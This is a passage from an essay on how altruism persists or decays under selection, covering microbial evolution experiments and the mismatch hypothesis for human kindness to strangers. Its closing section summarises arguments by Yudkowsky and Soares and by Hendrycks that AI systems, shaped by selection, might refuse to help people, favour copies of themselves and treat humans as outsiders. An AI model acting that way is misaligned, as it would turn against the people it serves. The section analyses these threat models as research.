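| 1% | 239 | 457 | 915 | 23,000 |
| 10% | 23 | 44 | 87 | 2,200 |

The size of the benefit doesn't appear anywhere in the calculation, so even very valuable help would disappear at the same speed.

If helpers had 1 per cent fewer children than non-helpers, nobody would notice in daily life. If non-helpers averaged two children each, a hundred helpers would have 198 between them. The decline would also start slowly. If 99 per cent of people helped at first, about 90 per cent would still help after 6,000 years. Had the decline begun with farming, about 10,000 years or 400 generations ago, 64 per cent would still help today. If helpers had 10 per cent fewer children, they would have disappeared long ago. So if inheritance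 were this simple, the survival of helpfulness would be evidence against a large, long-standing reduction in helpers' number of children, but not against a small one.

### Microbes that lost their social habits

Microbes reproduce quickly enough for researchers to watch such a decline. The bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* moves in groups. When it starves, its cells gather into fruiting bodies, where some become hardy spores. In *Loss of social behaviors by Myxococcus xanthus during evolution*, Velicer, Kroos and Lenski (1998) kept 12 populations for 1,000 generations in shaken liquid with plenty of food. Most became much worse at forming fruiting bodies and spores, and all 12 lost some or all of their ability to move in groups.

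The follow-up study *Rescue of Social Motility Lost during Evolution of Myxococcus xanthus* (Velicer, Lenski and Kroos, 2002) found that restoring group movement to the evolved bacteria made them less fit in liquid. Losing group movement had therefore been at least partly an advantage, not just the result of harmless mutations. A cell that stopped maintaining this unused machinery did better without having to exploit other cells.

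Plentiful food does not always have this effect. *Hidden paths to endless forms most wonderful* describes a later experiment in which well-fed populations on hard agar, where they used both of their ways of moving, largely kept the ability to form fruiting bodies. Populations on soft agar, where they used only group movement, tended to lose that ability. Populations that preyed on *E. coli* also kept far more of it than those that preyed on another bacterium, *Bacillus subtilis*. Whether the bacteria kept the ability often depended more on what they had to do to grow than on whether they still needed fruiting bodies.

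The social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* is a closer parallel to altruism, because some of its cells die for others. The amoebae live singly until food runs out, then gather. About a fifth die to form a stalk, and the rest become spores, which the stalk lifts to where they can disperse. Gilbert, Foster and colleagues found in *High relatedness maintains multicellular cooperation in a social amoeba* that the cells in wild groups are so closely related that destructive cheats should not spread.

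In 2011 Jennie Kuzdzal-Fick and colleagues reported an experiment that removed that protection. Walker, Sherpa and colleagues (2023) describe the design in *Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG*. Kuzdzal-Fick's team started 24 lines from one laboratory strain. In each round, they plated a million thoroughly mixed spores, which hatched, ate bacteria, multiplied and formed fruiting bodies. They then mixed the new spores and plated another million, continuing for 31 rounds, or about 290 generations. With this mixing, a mutant that avoided the stalk would nearly always have neighbours without the mutation to lift its spores.

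The disadvantage of cooperating here is far above 1 per cent. If cooperators turn four fifths of their cells into spores and cheats turn all of theirs, the ratio of cooperators to cheats falls by a fifth each round. Cooperators would then fall from 99 to 1 per cent of the population in about 41 rounds. By the end of the experiment, 19 of the 24 lines had evolved to cheat their ancestor, taking more than their share of the spores when the two were mixed. On average, 31 per cent of the clones in a line could not form a fruiting body when grown alone, and in one line the figure was 69 per cent. The more of these non-fruiting clones a mixture contained, the fewer spores it produced.

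The amoebae probably would not have lost the ability through mutation alone. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Close family ties keep cheaters in check, study finds*, the team also grew 90 lines for almost 1,000 generations by repeatedly picking one amoeba at random to start the next colony. These lines never formed fruiting bodies, and selection could do little to remove harmful mutations, yet none lost the ability. With no losses in roughly 90,000 generations across all the lines, the rate of mutations that destroy the ability is probably below 1 in 30,000 per generation. Even at that rate, mutation would take about 21,000 generations to remove the ability from half of a population if having it were no disadvantage.

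For the other comparison, Walker and colleagues used lines that researchers had mixed just as thoroughly but moved to fresh plates every 48 hours, before the amoebae could gather, so no amoeba could cheat another. After 30 transfers, or about 230 generations judging by the dilution, no clone had completely lost the ability to fruit, and only about 3 per cent formed misshapen fruiting bodies. The comparison is imperfect because these lines came from wild strains, not the laboratory strain. But Walker and colleagues also sequenced the 2011 lines and found that the same gene had mutated independently in 14 of the 24, which would be very unlikely without selection.

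Disuse did weaken some social traits. Larsen, Jahan and colleagues (2023), in *Reduced social function in experimentally evolved Dictyostelium discoideum*, kept ten wild strains from their social stage for 30 transfers. Afterwards their slugs, the crawling clusters that turn into fruiting bodies, didn't travel as far. The amoebae produced as many cells as before, but won a smaller share of the spores when mixed with another strain. They had lost some of their ability to exploit others, or to resist exploitation, so relaxed selection can erode selfish traits as well as helpful ones.

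The result at low relatedness also holds for a fungus. Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen (2016), in *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters*, compared two variants of *Neurospora crassa*, one that could fuse with other individuals and one that could not. Cheats spread in every line that could fuse, and the yield of spores in those lines fell to about a third on average. Cooperation stayed high in the variant that could not fuse.

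Cheating does not always explain what happens at low relatedness, though. In *Cheating does not explain selective differences at high and low relatedness*, Saxer, Brock and colleagues (2010) mixed eight wild strains of the amoeba and let them compete for ten social generations. One strain took over in all the high-relatedness populations and three predominated in the low-relatedness ones, but the strains' tendency to cheat didn't account for the difference. New cheats had little time to arise in ten generations, so this result is compatible with the longer experiment.

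More recent work suggests that some cooperative traits can survive while others disappear. *Bottleneck size drives the evolution of cooperative traits* followed four cooperative traits in *Myxococcus*, all of which were still under selection. When few cells survived to start each new round, selection favoured growth and fruiting body formation but worked against predation and germination, and this pattern reversed when many cells survived.

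### Shared iron in infected lungs

Outside the laboratory, the best-studied case comes from *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that can infect the lungs of people with cystic fibrosis for years. It releases molecules called siderophores to collect the iron it needs. Any nearby cell with the right receptor can take up a siderophore and its iron, so a cell that makes none can use those its neighbours release.

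*Loss of Social Behaviours in Populations of Pseudomonas aeruginosa* compared bacteria that had spent different lengths of time in the lung. As infections went on, the bacteria made less of all three secreted products that they share and that help them obtain nutrients. Two other traits, production of the pigment pyocyanin and the tendency to form films on surfaces, did not change, so general deterioration does not explain the decline.

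The bacteria might have stopped making siderophores because they no longer needed them. *Building the microbiome in health and disease* raises this possibility for secreted products in general, which may help the bacteria remodel the lung early on and then become less useful. *Pseudomonas aeruginosa Evolutionary Adaptation and Diversification in Cystic Fibrosis Chronic Lung Infections* leaves open whether disuse or cheating explains the loss.

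The order in which bacteria lose siderophore traits suggests that cheating, rather than disuse, drives the loss. According to *Microbial Primer*, strains that make no siderophores but can still take them up first replace the strains that make them. Once no strain is making any, the bacteria also lose the ability to take them up. They then make more use of another system, which takes iron from haem, the iron-rich part of blood pigment. Disuse would not explain why the bacteria kept the receptor while there were still siderophores to take up, or why they then turned to another source of iron. The new system seems less efficient, but no other cell can exploit it. *Privatisation rescues function following loss of cooperation*, which draws on samples taken from patients over time, also identifies cheating as a major cause. The bacteria still needed iron and lost only the shared means of getting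 it. The evidence that cheating explains the loss of the other secreted products is less clear.

### Squirrels that still know a snake

Some animal behaviour has lasted far longer without its original use. California ground squirrels in the Lake Tahoe basin have lived without predatory snakes for about 70,000 years, by an estimate Lahti and colleagues give. They still recognise a rattlesnake and throw sand at it, although they have lost nearly all their resistance to its venom. The Arctic ground squirrel has lived without snakes for an estimated 3 million years. It inspects a rattlesnake calmly, shows no sign of recognising it as a predator, and has no resistance to the venom.

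*The persistence and evolutionary consequences of vestigial behaviours* (Rayner, Sturiale and Bailey, 2022) collects similar cases. Village weaverbirds on Hispaniola kept rejecting foreign eggs for at least a century or two after leaving behind the cuckoos that laid them, even as their own eggs became less distinctive, which made foreign ones harder to spot. Male crickets on several Hawaiian islands have evolved silent wings, which protect them from a fly that finds them by their song. They still make the movements of singing, and some do so with no less effort after about 50 generations, even though singing uses a good deal of energy.

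Behaviour may last longer than bodily traits because it often appears only when something triggers it. A squirrel that never meets a snake spends no effort fighting one, so selection against the behaviour is weak, whereas an animal may have to keep making a protective substance even when it doesn't need the protection. Rayner and colleagues caution that nobody has tested this pattern quantitatively. Other animals, however, have lost their defences quickly. In one population of water fleas, a response to the smell of fish disappeared within ten years after predatory fish became less common.

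The squirrels are therefore a poor model for human helpfulness. A disposition to help strangers would be just as small a burden if strangers never needed anything, but people in cities encounter requests for help all the time, and every response takes time or effort. The crickets are a better comparison because they still spend energy on a behaviour that no longer works, but 50 generations is too short a period to show whether the behaviour will last.

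### What decides the outcome

The burden a trait places on survival and reproduction has the most predictable effect on whether it disappears. Some burdens come with a trait everywhere, and others depend on the surroundings. Developing armour plates slows the growth of young sticklebacks in fresh water but not in salt water, so the plates became a burden only in lakes. The same act of help can also become less of a burden, for example when the helper grows rich. Later mutations may reduce a burden too. In one population of potato beetles, a burden of resisting pesticide shrank between 1999 and 2005, apparently for this reason. Lahti and colleagues infer that older traits may be less of a burden to keep, because evolution has had longer to reduce their harmful effects.

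Links to other traits can protect behaviour that has no use of its own. Crickets probably go on moving their wings because the nerve circuits involved also serve other behaviour, which a mutation that stopped the movement could disrupt. Lahti and colleagues call this protection *buttressing pleiotropy* ("pleiotropy" means that one gene influences several traits). Concern for strangers might depend on the same capacities as concern for one's own children, in which case a mutation that weakened one would tend to weaken the other. This is plausible, but when Lahti and colleagues wrote, nobody had directly demonstrated such protection in a natural population. The protection might not be permanent either. If concern for strangers reduced people's reproductive success enough, selection would favour any mutation that weakened it without weakening concern for their children.

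Selection also depends on suitable mutations. The calculation started with non-helpers as 1 per cent of the population, but if everyone helped, helping could not decline until a non-helper appeared. A few mutations can be enough to remove a trait. In certain wild fruit flies, two to seven changes in the DNA of a single gene removed a wing spot. Migrants can speed up a loss by bringing in variants the population lacks, which may be why worms at a polluted site lost their resistance to cadmium within 9 to 18 generations of a clean-up. A trait that depends on many genes, each with a small effect, should usually change more gradually.

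The number of generations matters more than the number of years. The amoebae went through about 290 generations in 31 rounds, while 290 human generations take more than 7,000 years. That is much less time than the squirrels have had, so the survival of human concern in modern cities is weak evidence that it will last in the long run.

### From microbes to human motives

The experiments provide good evidence about biological altruism, meaning help that reduces the helper's own reproduction. When relatedness is low and others can benefit without helping, such help can decline within a few hundred generations. But an amoeba's contribution to the stalk depends on its genes in a way that a person's donation to Darfur does not. Humans reproduce sexually, many genes influence their behaviour, and selection can change a population only through the inherited part of the differences between people.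 A gift of money also need not reduce the number of children the giver has, in which case selection does not act against giving.

Even the claim that a human behaviour is an evolutionary leftover is hard to test. *Sex Differences in Children's Motivation and Action Patterns for Climbing* examines whether boys and girls climb differently because ancestral males and females differed more in size. Researchers can observe how children climb, but they can't remove the effects of upbringing. They also can't rerun human evolution with a different history, as they can with 24 lines of amoebae.

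People also learn motives from those who are not their parents. Celibate monks have kept up their way of life for many centuries by recruiting other people's children. Concern for strangers could spread this way even if those who felt it had fewer children, as long as enough of the next generation took it up.

Learning can also make a disposition disappear much faster than selection could. Moose that grow up where people have wiped out the predators are less watchful, without any genetic change. When wolves return, mothers that lose calves to them quickly become watchful. Human concern for strangers might similarly fade within a generation if children no longer saw anyone act on it, and return if later children did. The calculation of 915 generations would not help predict either change.

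The comparison with microbes is weaker still because people can reflect on what they do. The donor can learn that giving puts her at a disadvantage and decide to give anyway, which an amoeba cannot do when it forms a stalk. She can also try to persuade her children or neighbours to give. Selection might eventually affect the capacities she uses to decide whether to give, but no experiment on microbes can show how quickly or in which direction.

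## Whether human kindness to strangers is a leftover

Some people tip at a foreign restaurant they will never visit again. The waiter isn't a relative, nobody they know is watching, and no law requires it. *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?* uses this example to introduce a puzzle that also appears in the laboratory. In the *dictator game*, a person decides once how to divide real money between herself and an anonymous stranger. People are often generous, even though they could keep everything.

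The *mismatch hypothesis*, of which Dawkins's "misfiring" is one version, is that kindness to strangers is left over from life in small groups, where people usually met again and heard about each other's bad behaviour. On this view, an inclination to help benefited the helper in those groups, and people still have it even in one-off, private encounters, where helping brings them nothing.

The hypothesis has the advantage of using only causes that most biologists already accept. If selection for returned favours and good reputations also explains why people tip and give money away in dictator games, biologists need not add a further process such as selection between groups. Critics doubt that people are so easily confused about whom they will meet again.

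### Whether people can tell the difference

Fehr and Henrich (2003) made the best-known case against the hypothesis in *Is Strong Reciprocity a Maladaptation?* They wanted to explain *strong reciprocity*, a willingness to reward kindness and punish unfairness at one's own expense, even with nothing to gain later. In one-off exchange experiments, between 40 and 60 per cent of people who received a generous offer responded generously. Often a similar share gave nothing back, whatever the other person had done. Fehr and Henrich asked why so many people are completely selfish if generosity is a leftover that everyone inherited.

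They also argued that people are good at telling one-off dealings from repeated ones. In one experiment, members of a group could pay into a common fund and punish those who didn't. People who stayed in the same group contributed 95 per cent of their money, while people who met new partners each time contributed 60 to 70 per cent. In another, one player proposed how to divide a sum and the other could reject the proposal, leaving both with nothing. When future proposers could see how a player had responded in the past, 82 per cent of responders immediately held out for more.

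When Fehr and Henrich asked 120 participants whether they had believed the experimenter's promise of anonymity, 96 per cent said yes. If defenders of the leftover view argue that people consciously doubt such promises, this is good evidence against them, but an evolved inclination might influence people whatever they believe. Fehr and Henrich fairly complained that appeals to unconscious mechanisms are hard to refute unless someone says how the mechanisms work.

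The experiments count against a crude version of the hypothesis, in which people behave the same way with everyone, but not against a version in which people adjust only partly to the situation. The drop from 95 per cent to 60 or 70 shows that people notice the difference, but they still gave more than half of their money to partners they would not meet again.

Fehr and Henrich's other objection was that our ancestors probably did meet strangers. Among the !Kung of the Kalahari, a typical adult with grown children had about 24 exchange partners, and keeping in touch with them meant travelling over an area of at least 10,000 square kilometres with more than a thousand inhabitants. In the drought of 1952, seven groups gathered at a water hole that many of them had not used in living memory. Aboriginal Australians had elaborate rituals for admitting strangers to a camp and usually killed those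 who arrived without performing them. If ancestral life was similar, people who trusted everyone would have done badly, and selection should have produced people who could withhold help altogether.

These observations are of recent foragers, so they show that a foraging life can include many strangers but don't establish how many our ancestors met. Fehr and Henrich also pointed out that monkeys and apes in zoos often live in unnaturally large groups without becoming kind to strangers by mistake. I don't think this shows much, because unrelated primates cooperate so little in the wild that they have few helpful habits to misapply.

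### A cheap mistake and an expensive one

Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) made the hypothesis more precise in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*. They started from the fact that nobody can be sure they will never meet a stranger again. Someone who mistakes a single encounter for the start of a relationship wastes one favour, but someone who makes the opposite mistake may lose all the benefits of a long relationship. Selection should therefore favour people who make the first mistake quite often to avoid the second.

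The size of the effect is easy to calculate. When help costs 1 and is worth 3, helping a partner who plays tit for tat pays if the two can expect more than 1.5 meetings. Suppose that a traveller meets a stranger, that there is a probability p that this is the start of a relationship, and that relationships last ten meetings on average. The expected number of meetings is

10p + (1 − p),

which is more than 1.5 whenever p is above 0.5/9, or about 5.6 per cent. She should help even if she is 94 per cent sure that she will never see him again.

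This weakens one of Fehr and Henrich's arguments. They said that if people evolved to refuse help when another meeting was possible but unlikely, they should certainly refuse when it was impossible. But the expected number of meetings matters too, not just the chance of a second one. If p is 0.16, the traveller has only about a 14 per cent chance of meeting the stranger again, but if she does, many more meetings would probably follow, so she can expect 2.44 in all. With another stranger, whom she has a one-in-five chance of meeting again after each meeting, she can expect only 1.25. So selection could favour helping the first stranger and refusing the second, even though she is more likely to meet the second again.

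Delton and colleagues tested the idea with simulated populations of 500 agents. In each generation the agents formed pairs, which met either once or repeatedly, at random. Each agent received a cue about which kind of pair it was in, but the cues for the two kinds overlapped, so even the best possible judgement was sometimes wrong. Agents that did better left more offspring, and the simulations ran for 10,000 generations.

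In the first set of simulations, agents always formed the most accurate belief that the cue allowed. At the start, they almost never helped when they believed they would meet a partner only once, and this rate of helping then evolved. Half of all pairs met only once, and help gave the recipient three times what the helper lost.

| Chance that the belief was wrong | Average length of a relationship | Expected meetings | How often agents helped anyway |
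|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 5 rounds | 1.64 | 87% |
| 16% | 10 rounds | 2.44 | 96% |
| 7% | 10 rounds | 1.63 | 47% |

The expected number of meetings, which I have worked out from the other figures, is above 1.5 in every row.

In the second set, agents always acted on their beliefs, but the amount of evidence they needed to decide that an encounter was single could evolve, and they came to need a great deal. When benefits were modest, they helped in about 60 per cent of encounters that were actually single and refused in only 1 per cent of repeated ones.

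The simulations show that a tendency to help strangers can evolve as a by-product of reciprocity, and that people with this tendency can still tell single dealings from repeated ones. But Delton and colleagues gave their agents very few choices. An agent that decided to help played tit for tat, and one that decided not to help refused for as long as the pair kept meeting.

### What happens when agents have more choices

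Zefferman (2013), in *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-Shot Cooperation*, argued that this restriction produced the result. In Delton and colleagues' model, an initial refusal ruins a relationship because the agent can never change its mind, whereas people can usually make amends. Zefferman reran the simulations with agents that could make amends, using the same 750 combinations of settings.

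In one version, agents that refused at the first meeting began to help at the second, and helping in single encounters became less common. In another, some of the helpful agents were more forgiving than tit for tat and retaliated only after two refusals in a row. The unhelpful agents became "hesitant", meaning they refused once, helped at the second meeting, and then kept helping until their partner refused. In this version, help in single encounters almost disappeared.

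The reason is clear from a relationship of exactly ten meetings, where helping again takes 1 from the helper and gives 3 to the recipient. Two forgiving agents earn 20 each. A hesitant agent paired with a forgiving one gains 3 at the first meeting and 2 at each of the other nine, for a total of 21. Against a forgiving partner, then, it is better to start with a refusal even if the relationship is certain to last. Tit for tat would deter the hesitant agent by retaliating, but the quarrel leaves both worse off. The tit-for-tat agent ends up with 1, while a forgiving agent in its place would earn 17. So forgiving agents spread where some partners are hesitant, and hesitant agents then spread by exploiting them.

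Zefferman also worked out what would happen if agents had no cues, which should be the best case for helping strangers. With the original two strategies, a population that began by helping could resist invasion in more than 200 of 250 combinations of settings. That number fell to 160 when refusers could make amends, and to zero with hesitant and forgiving agents.

Delton and Krasnow (2014), in *An independent replication that the evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty explains*, replied that their model already predicted this. If refusing to cooperate is the best way to start even a long relationship, then mistaking a long relationship for a single encounter does no harm, and kindness to strangers should not evolve. They had assumed, as many of their opponents do, that reciprocity evolved, and asked what uncertainty would add rather than why reciprocity evolved in the first place.

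The reply is right about the logic, but it makes the original conclusion more conditional, because uncertainty makes people kind to strangers only if a helpful first move was the best way to begin a lasting relationship. If our ancestors could refuse a newcomer once and be forgiven, the calculation about expected meetings no longer applies. The evidence from living people doesn't settle how our ancestors behaved. Rossetti and Hilbe (2024) reviewed experiments and found that models of reciprocity predict fairly well when people will cooperate, but have trouble predicting which strategies they use in games with no fixed end, and the dispute is largely about strategies.

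Zimmermann and Efferson (2017), in *One-shot reciprocity under error management is unbiased and fragile*, raised two further problems. One was that the agents in such models are not biased, because they behave as an unbiased, rational agent would. The traveller in the example above is making a good bet. Her kindness becomes a mistake, and so a leftover, only where the chance of a relationship is much lower than it was for her ancestors.

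The other problem was that help in single encounters doesn't reliably evolve if agents can respond to new information about how long a relationship will last. A newcomer who is still in the camp after a month will probably stay, and someone who held back at first could start helping then. That would work only if the newcomer hadn't taken offence in the meantime, so this problem is closely related to Zefferman's.

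### Repeated dealings and rivalry between groups

Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024), in *Super-additive cooperation*, went further and argued that repeated dealings don't reliably produce cooperation even between partners who meet again. In their model, two players each start with 1 unit. The first gives any part of it to the second, the second then gives any part of her own unit to the first, and every gift doubles on the way. Players who meet repeatedly each receive a new unit every time.

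A player's strategy determines her opening gift and how she responds to her partner's last gift. *Escalating* players return more than they received, if they can, and two of them soon give everything. *De-escalating* players return less, and two of them end up giving nothing. Efferson and colleagues also allowed *ambiguous* strategies, which most earlier models left out. An ambiguous player raises low gifts and lowers high ones, so exchanges settle in the middle.

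These strategies ruin cooperation without becoming common. Escalating players often take over a population at first. Once everybody gives nearly everything, how strongly each would escalate hardly matters, so it drifts by chance until some populations are vulnerable to ambiguous players. The ambiguous players move in, and de-escalating players then replace them. Raising the number of meetings from 100 to 1,000 made almost no difference.

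Efferson and colleagues simulated populations of 40 groups, each with 24 people, in three situations. In the first, people dealt repeatedly with members of their own group, and groups did not compete. In the second, groups competed, but people dealt with each other only once. The third combined repeated dealings within groups with competition between them. The researchers also varied other assumptions, such as how many people migrated and how often the richer group won, which gave 936 combinations, and they simulated 50 populations for each.

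Competition between groups rarely produced cooperation on its own. It did so only if 8 people in each group migrated per generation rather than 16, if the richer group was very likely to win, and if people migrated before they played rather than afterwards, when they would take their gains with them. Repeated dealings and competition together produced much more cooperation than they did separately, and over a much wider range of conditions. Differences between groups made up only 4 to 7 per cent of the variation in strategies, but that was enough to protect escalating players from the drift that otherwise eliminated them.

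The combined model also predicts that people will make generous opening gifts and escalate with members of their own group, but make small gifts and de-escalate with everyone else. Efferson and colleagues looked for this pattern in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea, among the Ngenika and the Perepka, who live about 30 kilometres apart and remember no hostilities between them. The 143 participants each played the game once, anonymously, and knew only which group their partner belonged to. Each received five kina, about half a high daily wage for casual work.

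The results matched the prediction. The odds of a larger opening gift were about six times as high when the partner came from the same group. Second players, who stated in advance how they would respond to each possible gift, escalated with their own group and de-escalated with the other. Their odds of making a larger return were nearly five times as high within the group.

The experiment is good evidence that people treat outsiders differently, but weaker evidence about why. Participants had lived among people they could trust to different degrees, and could have learned this pattern rather than inherited it. The model can't separate these explanations either, since Efferson and colleagues say that group competition could mean war or the replacement of one group's culture by another's. The model also left out uncertainty about whether a relationship would last, to give repeated dealings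 the best chance of working. Delton and colleagues' argument is based on that uncertainty, so the model did not test it directly.

Even if the model is right, kindness in one-off dealings is partly a leftover. Efferson and colleagues think a psychology formed by repeated dealings may be necessary but not sufficient to explain it, and they add war or some other rivalry to the history. But their model explains kindness to unfamiliar members of one's own group and predicts very little kindness to foreigners, so the woman who sends a cheque to Darfur is harder to explain with this model than with the simple mismatch hypothesis.

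### Norms and habits

Zefferman preferred the explanation that people evolved to learn the norms of whatever society they grew up in. Repeated dealings can support many patterns of behaviour, so selection would have favoured people who learned the local pattern and followed it. On this view, someone who is generous in a dictator game is following the norms she grew up with.

The main evidence comes from comparisons between societies. In 2010, Joseph Henrich and colleagues published "Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment", a study of 15 populations that included foragers, herders, farmers and wage earners. Participants played three anonymous, one-off games for about a day's local wage. In the dictator game, average gifts ranged from about a quarter of the money to nearly half. People gave more where households bought more of their food instead of producing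 it, and in some of the games so did members of world religions. Larger communities were more willing to punish unfair offers.

A single inherited inclination can't explain such large differences unless local conditions strengthen or weaken it. People were also fairest in societies where buying from strangers is routine. If fairness in one-off dealings were simply an inherited mistake, the people with the most practice at such dealings might have learned to keep the money. Markets seem to go with norms about treating strangers fairly, perhaps because trade with strangers depends on them.

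The study compared existing societies, so it can't establish that markets made people fairer. Fair-minded societies may find it easier to develop markets, and people used to money may have understood the games differently. Evolution could still explain some of the giving, because even the least generous populations gave away about a quarter of the money. That might reflect an inherited inclination, a local custom of sharing, or both.

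Alexander Peysakhovich and David Rand showed in "Habits of Virtue" (2016) that experience within a single session can change how people treat strangers. Participants first played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. For some, the games usually lasted many rounds, so cooperating could benefit them, while for others most games ended after one round. Everyone then played several one-off games with new partners. Those who had played the long games gave more, trusted more and were more willing to punish selfishness. The effect appeared mainly in people who tended to answer trick questions intuitively.

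This is mismatch on a much smaller scale. The participants applied a rule that had worked in one situation to another where it brought them nothing, but they had learned the rule less than an hour earlier. The result gives the general idea of mismatch some support, because people carried habits from repeated dealings into single ones. It also means that ordinary life could produce the kindness that the evolutionary version attributes to the distant past, since most people's families, schools and jobs resemble the long games. But the experiment doesn't show how long such habits last.

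### Pictures of eyes

If people are inclined to act as if somebody may be watching, a picture of eyes might make them more generous, even if they know it is only a picture. Kevin Haley and Daniel Fessler reported in 2005 that participants gave more in a dictator game when the computer screen displayed stylised eyes. The following year, Melissa Bateson, Daniel Nettle and Gilbert Roberts described an experiment in a university coffee room where people put money for their drinks in a box. A notice above the box showed eyes in some weeks and flowers in others. People paid nearly three times as much in the weeks with eyes.

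In 2017, Stefanie Northover and colleagues combined the results of many such experiments in two meta-analyses, one of how much people gave and one of whether they gave anything. Neither found that pictures of eyes increased generosity. A 2019 meta-analysis by Keith Dear and colleagues did find that they reduced bad behaviour such as littering and theft. Pictures of eyes may therefore still have some effect, but that finding is not good evidence about kindness.

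The weak evidence for the watching-eyes effect removes some popular support for the mismatch hypothesis but does it little harm, because an inclination to help strangers could be a leftover even if it doesn't respond to a photograph. The weak evidence also helps Zimmermann and Efferson's critics a little. Zimmermann and Efferson had objected that error-based models fit badly with the watching-eyes experiments, but the models don't need to explain the effect if it doesn't exist.

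### How much each explanation covers

No experiment has measured how much of people's kindness to strangers comes from each source, and the sources may not be separable. An inherited readiness to learn from repeated dealings, for example, would be part of both the mismatch hypothesis and the theory of norms. Learned norms and habits best explain why people in one society give twice as much as people in another, and why a short series of games can change what people do. A history of rivalry fits people's tendency to favour their own groups, though they could also learn to do this. The mismatch hypothesis is most useful for explaining why people nearly everywhere give at least something. I think it is a plausible part of the explanation, but models in which it works depend heavily on what our ancestors could do after a first refusal.

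Laboratory games may also exaggerate the puzzle. *Why humans might help strangers* (2015) points out that the payoffs in these games make helping biologically altruistic, while a small kindness outside the laboratory may not be.

The donor to Darfur is harder to explain than the tipper, because she isn't dealing with anyone she might meet again and the children don't belong to her group. Her concern for hungry children probably has evolved roots, but whether she acts on it when they live so far away must depend a good deal on what she has learned and thought about. Her giving also depended on the invention of international charities.

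The tipper's reasons can depend on which explanation is right. If he tips only to get good service next time, he should stop when he realises that there will be no next time. If he tips because it is the custom, the custom may itself give him a reason, since employers pay waiters less where customers are expected to make up the difference. He would not have that reason in a country without the custom. The donor's reason does not depend on custom, because the children need food whether or not people in her country usually send it.

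## Whether artificial minds can acquire human concern for others

The donor's concern for the children in Darfur developed in a brain that natural selection had shaped, among people who taught her to care, and partly through her own thinking. An artificial mind has no such brain, but it can learn from people and perhaps reason as they do. Whether that could give it a concern like hers depends on how much of human kindness comes from the evolved brain.

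### Accidents of primate history

In *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Nate Soares argue that kindness came from particular accidents that the training of AI systems does not repeat. Their main example is that people wince when they see someone drop a rock on his toe. In their account, our ancestors needed to predict who would help them and who would betray them. Brains are hard to predict, but our ancestors could use their own, similar brains as models by imagining themselves in another's place. The pain they imagined carried over into their own feelings, and sympathy grew from this.

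AI developers train a network by *gradient descent*, making many small adjustments that reduce its errors. A new network cannot understand people by using itself as a model, as humans can, because it has no toes, no pain and no humanlike brain. It has to learn about people as something unlike itself. Yudkowsky and Soares compare kindness to the blood in a human arm, which a robot arm works without. They also imagine aliens who became good at mathematics before they formed large groups. These aliens might care about relatives in exact proportion to their shared genes, and about nobody else.

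Human concern for others also depends on accidents of culture. Yudkowsky and Soares think slavery might not have ended as it did without the Christian belief that God made everyone. A different species would have reacted differently to the same events, so they doubt that developers can instill this concern in an AI simply by raising it like a child.

They call their account of the wince a guess and admit that they have simplified it. Even if it is right, imagining someone's pain is not the same as caring about it, since a torturer can imagine a victim's pain very well. Something else must have favoured people who responded to imagined pain by helping. Parental care, infants' need to win over carers, and hunters' need for partners could each have had this effect, which suggests that kindness had more than one possible origin and was less of an accident than they think. But AI training doesn't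 reproduce those conditions either.

### Hendrycks on selection among machines

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that AI systems will also undergo natural selection, because companies and armies copy the systems that do best and drop the rest. He expects this to favour systems that spread, intentionally or not, at people's expense. He also argues that most of the mechanisms that made people helpful would not make machines helpful to people.

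Hendrycks thinks direct reciprocity would last only while people had something to offer. Suppose a machine gives up 1 unit of benefit each time it helps a person who plays tit for tat, and the person's help is worth B units to the machine. Helping does better than refusing if the chance of another meeting is above 1/B. When B is 3, the threshold is one third. If the machine becomes so capable that B falls to 0.5, it does better by refusing even if the two are certain to meet again. Hendrycks observes that people seldom cooperate with ravens, for much the same reason. A machine's good reputation among people is likewise worth only the help they can provide.

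However, this argument depends on how much the machine gives up by helping. If it gave up only 0.01 and human help was worth 0.5 to it, a 2 per cent chance of another meeting would be enough to sustain reciprocity. Reciprocity fails when the machine gains less from human help than it gives up by helping, which may happen long after people fall behind, or never.

Hendrycks writes that kin selection works only when the cost-benefit ratio is greater than relatedness. This reverses Hamilton's rule, which requires relatedness to be greater than the ratio of cost to benefit. But Hendrycks's conclusion that machines would favour similar machines over people follows from the correct version. People don't carry a machine's code, so their relatedness to it is about zero. Two copies of one system in a varied population have a relatedness of 1, so selection would favour help between them whenever the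 benefit exceeded the cost.

Selection between groups might fail to make machines care about people, and might even make them hostile. It would favour teams of people and machines only if they outdid teams of machines alone, which would require the people to contribute something. Rivalry between groups can also favour hostility to outsiders, as it did in Choi and Bowles's simulations, and people would be outsiders to a team of machines.

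Hendrycks also considers whether intelligent machines would reason their way to morality, as Singer's escalator suggests. He says this requires that reason can discover moral truths, that those truths are good for people, and that machines act on them. Even if reason can discover moral truths, they might not be good for people. A machine that maximised total pleasure, for example, might replace human beings with something that produced pleasure more efficiently. Hendrycks has more hope for safeguards that people design, such as better training objectives, an artificial conscience and institutions that restrain selfish systems.

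For most of these mechanisms, Hendrycks asks whether helping people would benefit the machine or its group. A commenter on his paper objected that this is the wrong test and cited Richard Joyce, who points out that evolved mechanisms can produce behaviour that isn't itself adaptive. A machine might come to care about people while they were useful and go on caring afterwards. Or it might learn a concern for other machines broad enough to include people, as some human concern includes animals. People campaign against factory farming, for example, which Hendrycks's analysis would not lead us to expect.

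The objection is sound, but the precedent is not very comforting, since most people who are kind to one another still eat farmed animals. A leftover concern could also disappear faster in machines. At a fitness disadvantage of 1 per cent, the decline takes 915 generations, which would be about 460 years if developers replaced their systems every six months, and two and a half years if systems copied themselves daily.

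### Breeding or natural selection

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich say they think selfishness usually comes from *blind* selection, in which nobody chooses what reproduces. They agree that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection, because systems vary, pass on their features and succeed to different degrees. But dog breeding meets those conditions too, and breeders have produced many gentle dogs by not breeding aggressive ones. When Boudry and Friederich wrote, people still decided which AI systems to build, copy and release, so they considered those systems domesticated.

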